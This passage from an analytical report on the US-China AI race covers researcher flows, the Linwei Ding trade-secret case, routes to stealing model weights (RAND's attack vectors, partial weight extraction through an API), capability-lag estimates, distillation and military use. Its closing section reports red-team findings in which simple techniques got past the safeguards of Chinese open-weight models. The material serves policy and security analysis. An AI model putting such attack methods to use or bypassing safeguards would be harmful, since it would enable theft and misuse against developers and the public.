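| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |

People who had trained in China and worked in America made up about 16% of all these researchers in both years, a figure found by multiplying the last two rows. The share with Chinese degrees grew from 29% to nearly half, so the proportion of that group working in America fell from just over half to roughly a third. Almost all of the growth in the share with Chinese degrees came from people working outside the United States, mostly in China.

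More recent departures are harder to interpret. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for China this year, but it covers every discipline and gives no figure for comparable scientists who stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how visa delays and suspicion of espionage push some researchers to leave. China's own AI companies also now offer work at the frontier, though pay is still higher in America. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

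### The Linwei Ding case

Researchers who change jobs may use their skills, but not their former employer's files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text into the notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

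The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google uses these to train and run large models. The charges did not involve the weights of any model.

While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The prosecution's account of the trial describes his plans and pitches but no finished machine.

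Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. A superseding indictment in February 2025 raised that to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which require proof that the accused knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government (Justice Department, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*). A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, in what the FBI called the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

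In August, less than seven months after that conviction, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China's computing catch up, but Chhabria did not think this was enough. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

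Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

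### Stealing weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though a state that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret. The known losses are smaller. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, and in January 2024 someone with access to an older Mistral model leaked a compressed copy. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models.

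Attackers can recover a small part of a model's weights through an ordinary API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reconstructed the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. To get a whole frontier model, a thief would still have to copy the file containing its weights.

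*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways attackers could try to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five levels of security, according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
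| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting very few people reach them, and watching for employees who might steal them. The higher security levels also require hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model is running, and close control over who makes and delivers the company's equipment. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

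Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic is one of the cheaper ways to protect model weights, because they are so large. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief would need 52 days to copy an uncompressed model the size of Kimi K3, or 13 days after compressing it to four bits per weight. The cap would not protect documents, since Ding's 2,000 pages would have passed through in minutes.

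The most secure arrangement, keeping a model locked in an isolated building, is possible for an experimental model. It is hard to combine with selling a product, because a model that answers millions of customers has to run on many machines connected to the outside world.

### Whether a lead can last

Rivals matched o1 quickly, but Epoch AI argues that a lab can keep its lead even if secrets leak quickly, because copying helps both sides. Researchers move in both directions between well-funded and poorer labs, and large labs still follow the academic literature. If both sides gain about equally, a lab with ten times as much computing power keeps its advantage.

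To indicate how large spillovers can be, Epoch AI cites an economics paper which found that a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable to AI capability, and it is weak evidence about AI labs. Although spillovers can run both ways, a leading lab has fewer discoveries to copy than a lab behind it, even if it reads every paper.

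Reasoning models are a difficult case for Epoch AI. It roughly estimates that training R1 took a tenth of the computing used for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. It considers reasoning an unusually large gain in efficiency that few other ideas will match. R1 was also catching up with a model that already had an announced successor, since OpenAI had presented o3 a month before R1 came out.

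DeepSeek's history suggests that it needed a stronger base model more than it needed a secret. In February 2024 it introduced the GRPO algorithm and used it on a model with 7 billion weights, raising the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Much larger gains came after DeepSeek had spent about 2.8 million chip-hours training V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Turning V3 into R1 took only about 147,000 more chip-hours, not counting failed experiments. A leaked description of o1 in early 2024 might have persuaded DeepSeek to train for longer and on harder problems, but it would not have given the company V3.

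## The size of the US lead and how much of the catching-up comes from distillation

Researchers usually express the US lead as a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Estimates published in 2026 for the best Chinese models run from a couple of weeks to about eight months. The researchers use different tests and disagree about how close a follower's score must be to count as a match.

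### How Epoch AI measures the lag

A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index. As scaling01 explains, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of a question. It predicts that a model with capability *C* will get this score on a benchmark:

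score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *a* sets how quickly scores rise around that point as capability increases. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50% and one with 158 would score 69%. Epoch AI observes only the scores, so it uses a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The models need not all have taken the same benchmarks. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 150.

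Epoch AI estimated how many months Chinese models lag behind US ones. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model available and calculated how long ago the leading US model had last been no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In this analysis, from early 2026, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. At the time of the analysis, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in late January 2026, but by only one point.

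A later analysis by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with the best models of any kind. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed, so the two analyses compare much the same companies. The difference between their results doesn't show that China cut its lag from seven months to four, because the second analysis covers a different period and has a more generous rule for what counts as a match. When Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models in October 2025, it found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so on that measure the US lead grew slightly.

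### Why 8 points can mean four months

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gain should take nearly seven months, not four.

Epoch AI's rule for when one model matches another explains about two months of the difference. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch AI randomly resamples them many times and recalculates every model's capability each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its best estimate is lower. If Epoch AI used only the best estimates, the average lag would be six months.

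The US frontier also moves in jumps. These are some of the scores behind the 2026 figures:

| Release date | Model | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 149.94 |

The best US score stayed near 150 for more than three months after GPT-5 came out, then rose by almost 8 points in less than four months. When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April, it was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. If GLM-5.1 is counted as equal to GPT-5, the lag was 4.6 months, measured from 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead. That lag covers only the rise, while the average of 14 points a year also includes the flat months before it.

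Strictly, though, GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points less than GPT-5. If that difference counts, the lag starts at GPT-5's release in August and is eight months. But Epoch AI's scores often change by more than this when it adds new results. For example, it has scored o3 at both 147.27 and 147.06. A lag averaged over many days is therefore much more reliable than one based on a single model.

### Government evaluations and Kimi K3

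The US government measures the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading US models. The following April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

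CAISI also uses a method based on item response theory, but on its scale a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. The Commerce Department also enforces the limits on chip sales to China, so it has some interest in showing that they work. But CAISI's estimate of eight months is close to one from people outside government, described below.

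Three months later, Kimi K3 seemed to make these estimates obsolete. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in Arena's tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and said that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

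Moonshot's own results were less dramatic. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks. None tested long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and they included little serious mathematics.

The same author then measured K3's lag on two scales. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. On the Capabilities Index, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on the author's estimated score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), which included early results from Epoch AI. Each range comes from the US models that score just below and just above K3, and counting from the weaker one gives the longer lag. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard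 mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

| Source | Followers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| scaling01, Capabilities Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
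| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The Decoder reported that a British government institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Most estimates based on broad sets of tests fall between four and eight months. The claims that the lag is a few weeks rely on tests in which K3 did unusually well.

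All these figures measure how long ago US models had the capability that the follower has now. A customer or a government may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the current US frontier. scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, would score 161. If past trends continued, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. This 11-month lag is longer than the backward-looking one mainly because Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier US models.

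A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast the technology is moving. scaling01 says that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, where length is how long the task takes a person. On that trend, a model five months behind the leader can handle tasks about 40% as long.

### What the benchmarks miss

Developers can train a model to do well on published tests, sometimes without making it much more useful. *How far behind are open models?* looked for signs of this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret. It found that open models were four to six months behind the closed frontier on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Lambert, in Interconnects, says Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently because they need high scores to attract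 attention, and that this makes them look a bit closer than they are.

The difference between public and private tests could have other causes, such as the private ones covering subjects in which open models are weaker. But Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

Companies do not release every model as soon as they finish it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch AI measures its lag from April. Measuring from the announcement would add four months to the lag of any model that had just matched o3. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before outsiders did. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the lag between the two sides' internal models could be longer or shorter than the lag between their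 public ones. scaling01 expects the internal lag to be longer, partly because US companies spend more time on safety tests before a release.

None of the estimates directly measures how much paid work a model can do. A model may need more tokens than a rival to reach the same answer, and a company short of chips may be unable to serve many customers at once. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that the closed US labs could gain another advantage by using reinforcement learning on feedback from their users. A developer receives less of that feedback when other companies host its models. But a lower price can make up for a lag when a task is easy enough for both models. Axios reported that K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8.

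### Estimates of distillation's contribution

A large contribution from distillation doesn't mean that the model would have been much worse without it. A developer who loses access to Claude can hire people to write examples, use an open-weight model as a teacher or spend more on reinforcement learning. If these substitutes work well, losing access could delay the developer by only a few weeks, even if Claude had written much of the fine-tuning data.

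The US government makes the largest claims about distillation's role. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI used the words "critical core" to describe it. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. The agencies have not published any comparison of a Chinese model trained with and without American outputs, and some of the dates they give for DeepSeek are impossible.

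Anthropic attributes a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation. It argues that the technique delivers capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Its evidence is the number of exchanges it traced to each company, which measures how much text the companies collected but not how much the text improved their models. The companies probably considered the text useful, since they ran thousands of accounts to collect it. But it was cheap compared with training a large model, so even a modest benefit would have justified buying it.

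Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips by cutting the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a company had a tenth of its rival's compute, a threefold saving from distillation would reduce the rival's effective advantage to 3.3 to one, and a fivefold saving would reduce it to two to one.

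The estimate draws on three kinds of evidence. On GPQA Diamond, the small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers matched ordinary models with several times more pre-training, and on mathematics the saving was more than a hundredfold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. People preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that OpenAI's mini models have several times fewer weights than their teachers. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and combining the savings takes a good deal of guesswork because they are in different units (training, data and model size).

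Its estimate would at least help explain why the lag has stayed fairly steady. If Chinese companies have always had about a tenth as much compute as US companies and made up part of the difference by copying, they would stay behind without falling much further back. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow little over the next two to three years. Tang Jie, whom it identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

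In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in what Chinese labs achieve after pre-training, and that its effect would be hard to express as a change in how far they lag behind US labs. His doubts about DeepSeek were based on the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first report, but Anthropic later counted 12 million in two weeks of July.

Lambert has since argued that distillation matters less than it used to. Before companies scaled up reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning accounted for more of a model's improvement over its base model, so training on a rival's answers helped more. Those answers still help a developer get started in a new field. Lambert was replying to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who thinks that Chinese labs distil during reinforcement learning itself and that distillation is becoming more important. If so, access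 to Claude would become more valuable as reinforcement learning grows. Lambert thinks the strongest models cost too much to use this way, but Anthropic describes Claude being used as a grader, which gives Thompson's argument some support.

Beren Millidge thinks distillation is oversold and that cutting Chinese labs off from it would not hamper them massively. He works at the AI company Zyphra, which he says also trains on other models' outputs. He thinks the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, and that distilled text only helps a model solve enough problems at the start to have something to learn from. A developer without such text can have the model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the best attempts and repeat, though this uses more compute. Millidge says the usual obstacles are building varied tasks and scoring them reliably.

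Millidge points to DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. But when DeepSeek tested a smaller model, distillation from R1's answers worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. Both results make sense if a strong base model can learn to reason well without examples, while a weaker one needs them. The largest Chinese developers now have strong base models, so Millidge's argument is more convincing for them than for small companies.

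Millidge also compares distillation with US labs' purchases from data companies, for which experts are paid to write down their reasoning. He says Chinese labs copy the models trained on this data because it is cheaper. China has plenty of experts too. Interconnected likewise expects that ending unauthorised distillation completely would be only "a temporary setback for some labs". Its author even suggests that letting some distillation continue might help keep a rival behind, arguing that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, which Lambert disputes.

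Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They have a reason to play down distillation's role, but few researchers would dispute that the other factors matter. In written testimony for a congressional hearing, Kyle Chan described distillation as one way for Chinese labs to cope with scarce compute, alongside trying to make their models more efficient.

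The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*. When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5, the Commerce Department was already investigating whether companies such as Moonshot were using advanced US chips illegally, CTV News reported. If they were, some of the progress officials attribute to distillation came from American hardware.

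Two models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on how much a good teacher model helps in distillation. Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.8 on the Capabilities Index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. OpenAI could use its own frontier models as teachers without anyone's permission, yet its model did no better. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI may have cared more about making a small model that was cheap to run. Still, the comparison suggests that having access to the best teacher models does not guarantee a better model.

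scaling01 tried to find distillation's effect in the timing of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese labs began to improve faster than the US ones between August and October 2025, which might be when large-scale distillation took off. The author does not put much trust in this. Following a path that others have shown to work is easier than finding it, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. They may also have concentrated on the skills that the index rewards.

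### The delay of GLM-5.5

The Chinese company Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. On 26 November Reuters reported that the model was still unreleased, in an article published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. Z.ai hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year.

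The safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The person said Moonshot had begun to distil from Google and Meta models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the defences slow Chinese developers down, but it is weak. It comes from one anonymous person, who said the defences were part of the reason for Z.ai's delay but not how many weeks they explained. A company that is late may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineering. At the time of the report, the delay was about a month.

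Several other things changed at Z.ai in the same period:

- GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4. Training a model that large takes more chips and gives engineers new problems to solve.
- Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Staff who worked on it were presumably not working on GLM-5.5.
- The company had partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. Moving training software to a different type of chip can take a long time.
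- The US rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November.

The chip rule probably did not cause the original delay, because a model due in November should have been almost finished by the 19th. But Reuters' source said the restrictions might delay GLM-5.5 further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If that happens, both sides of the argument will be able to cite the delay as evidence.

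The effect of the defences is harder to interpret because Moonshot kept distilling by switching to another American model. Its delay shows only how much the switch slowed it down. Having no American model to copy could have slowed it much more.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The safeguards and the chip rule do not affect every Chinese developer equally, so researchers could compare how different companies fare over the next year.

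| | Trains on US chips abroad | Has a domestic alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accused of large-scale distillation | Moonshot | Z.ai, in part |
| Not among the companies Anthropic named | ByteDance | No clear case |

If the safeguards matter most, progress at Moonshot and Z.ai should slow while ByteDance keeps its pace. If compute matters most, Moonshot and ByteDance should suffer more than Z.ai. The score each company reaches for a given amount of compute would be a better measure than release dates, since companies can release a weaker model on time.

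This comparison covers only three companies, and ByteDance may be distilling without Anthropic having noticed. Interconnected separates independent labs from those inside big technology companies. Comparing these two groups would include more companies, but Anthropic has accused labs in both of distilling.

Researchers could also compare skills within a single model. American providers sell coding help freely but try to block requests for cyberattacks. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese models should be further behind on skills that American models refuse to demonstrate. K3 seems to fit this pattern. It does well at coding but is far behind the US frontier at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. But CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark with only 41 tasks, so a score near 50% could be off by about 15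 percentage points by chance. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking.

A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. A lab could fine-tune one copy of a strong base model on a frontier model's reasoning and another on examples from people or weaker models, then give both the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran a similar test with the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, but the distilled version received no reinforcement learning afterwards, so the test could not show whether the other version would eventually have caught up. In the controlled experiment, a lasting advantage for the distilled copy would mean that Lambert and Millidge underestimate distillation. If the other copy caught up, the extra compute it needed would directly measure how much distillation saves.

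## Military and security uses of capabilities that have spread

Governments worry about the spread of AI partly because armed forces, spies and police in other countries may use it. Academic papers, purchasing notices and the records of one American company show that some already do. There is much less evidence on whether militaries that used a foreign model gained much from it, or whether they had something just as good at home.

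### ChatBIT

In 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to The Japan Times (2024). The researchers built ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models, with 13 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military conversations, The Decoder reported. A model of that size would fit on one data-centre chip. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy" (Daily Maverick, 2024).

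The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built on Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate summary and Vicuna answered incorrectly. Because both models started from Llama, the comparison mostly measures what the military training text added. It doesn't show whether an intelligence analyst would work faster or better with ChatBIT.

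Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation think tank in Washington, found similar projects elsewhere. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose radar-jamming strategies and measured a 25% to 31% rise in scores, though only in their own simulation. A team at the arms maker NORINCO studied Llama 2 for controlling simulated forces in training exercises.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

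Chinese military interest shifted quickly to DeepSeek after R1 came out. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a South China Morning Post report that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles by March 2025. In June, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It relied on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and contractors have an interest in making such claims.

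DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese models, so their military use is relevant here only to the extent that foreign outputs, weights or methods helped to make them. Most of the evidence comes from notices in which PLA units ask companies for bids. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the past three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes further examples from the joint House committee report of November 2026.

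| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cybersecurity training facility | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
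| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software development on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 notice is probably the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If so, a PLA laboratory was asking for American chips to run a model built on an American one, which is a more direct foreign contribution than any known in DeepSeek's larger models.

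Some notices may describe the same project. The House committees cite a 10 July notice with a request for DeepSeek in a cyber training facility. Both that notice and the March 2025 notice contain the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, not what it received or how well it worked. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also list companies that won contracts. They found dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, has also said openly that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

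Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Some say DeepSeek needs less computing, which would suit drones and other equipment with little power. Others report delays, results that are hard to reproduce, and "over-aggressive target assignments". Some of this literature is technically unreliable. R1 and V3 are the same size, and neither would fit on a small drone, yet Cheung and Lau report one group's view that R1 is too big for small platforms and that the "more compact" V3 would suit them better.

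The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

### Military research that used American outputs

Some military-linked researchers in China do their own distillation, training models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them compiled by Jamestown, and found that such researchers use distillation widely (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military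 networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media.

Both teachers were cheap models well below the frontier, but they were apparently good enough for the researchers, who wanted a small model for one task. Reuters' examples closest to combat use are an image-processing model for drones and a target-recognition model tested in simulated naval operations, but Reuters doesn't name an American teacher for either. The researchers behind these two models may have distilled them from their own models, so the two papers aren't evidence that American capability reached a weapon.

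In January 2026, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from using a model's public answers to copy it, according to MyJoyOnline's longer version of a Reuters story.

### Security users in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that several of the customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude were security users. The identifications are Anthropic's own assessment, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

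One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers "likely affiliated with the PLA", wanted an analysis of footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek's customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, with a tool for comparing people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek customer was an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Defence Ministry. Anthropic titles this case "Russian defense agency", which goes further than its description, since the operator may have been a contractor.

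None of these people had chosen Claude, so the records are better evidence that security users rely on Chinese online services than that they seek out American ones. Anthropic doesn't say how Claude answered these requests or whether the answers were useful.

Some people have used Claude to develop military software despite Anthropic's restrictions. A researcher whom Anthropic links to Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, used it to build planning software for electronic warfare. A group in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for a rocket, but their field test appears to have failed. A group of Russian freelancers used it to work on software for a drone swarm. They claimed to have funding from the Defence Ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this.

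In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. The ban did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on local models inside the country.

### Whether safeguards pass to a student model

In February 2026, Anthropic said that models distilled without permission were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it said that the safeguards do not transfer. This is certainly true of request checks and account bans, which a distilled model can't learn from text.

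Refusals are different, because Claude itself has learned to refuse some requests. A student model could also learn to refuse if the collected text contained enough examples, but a developer collecting solved programming problems has little reason to keep refusals. The Shanghai team's student model became slightly less safe overall, which is consistent with this. A developer can also add refusals later with its own training, so an unsafe student model reflects the developer's choices as well as the method.

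Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the text collected for distillation contains little about those subjects. This is plausible, since a model that learns to plan and check its work in mathematics may do the same in other technical fields. But Anthropic has published no scores for this finding and doesn't identify the teacher or student models. It also doesn't say whether a student would gain as much from an open-weight teacher or from more reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the danger comes from copying Claude in particular.

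### How Chinese open-weight models respond to dangerous requests

Outside tests have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models, though the results vary with the task.

| Tester | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks but blocked some other requests |
| SaferAI, a non-profit | GLM-5.2 | Refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks |
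| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |

CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", a milder assessment than SaferAI's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that Claude Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's cyber tasks so consistently that the group could not finish testing it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the joint result for K3.

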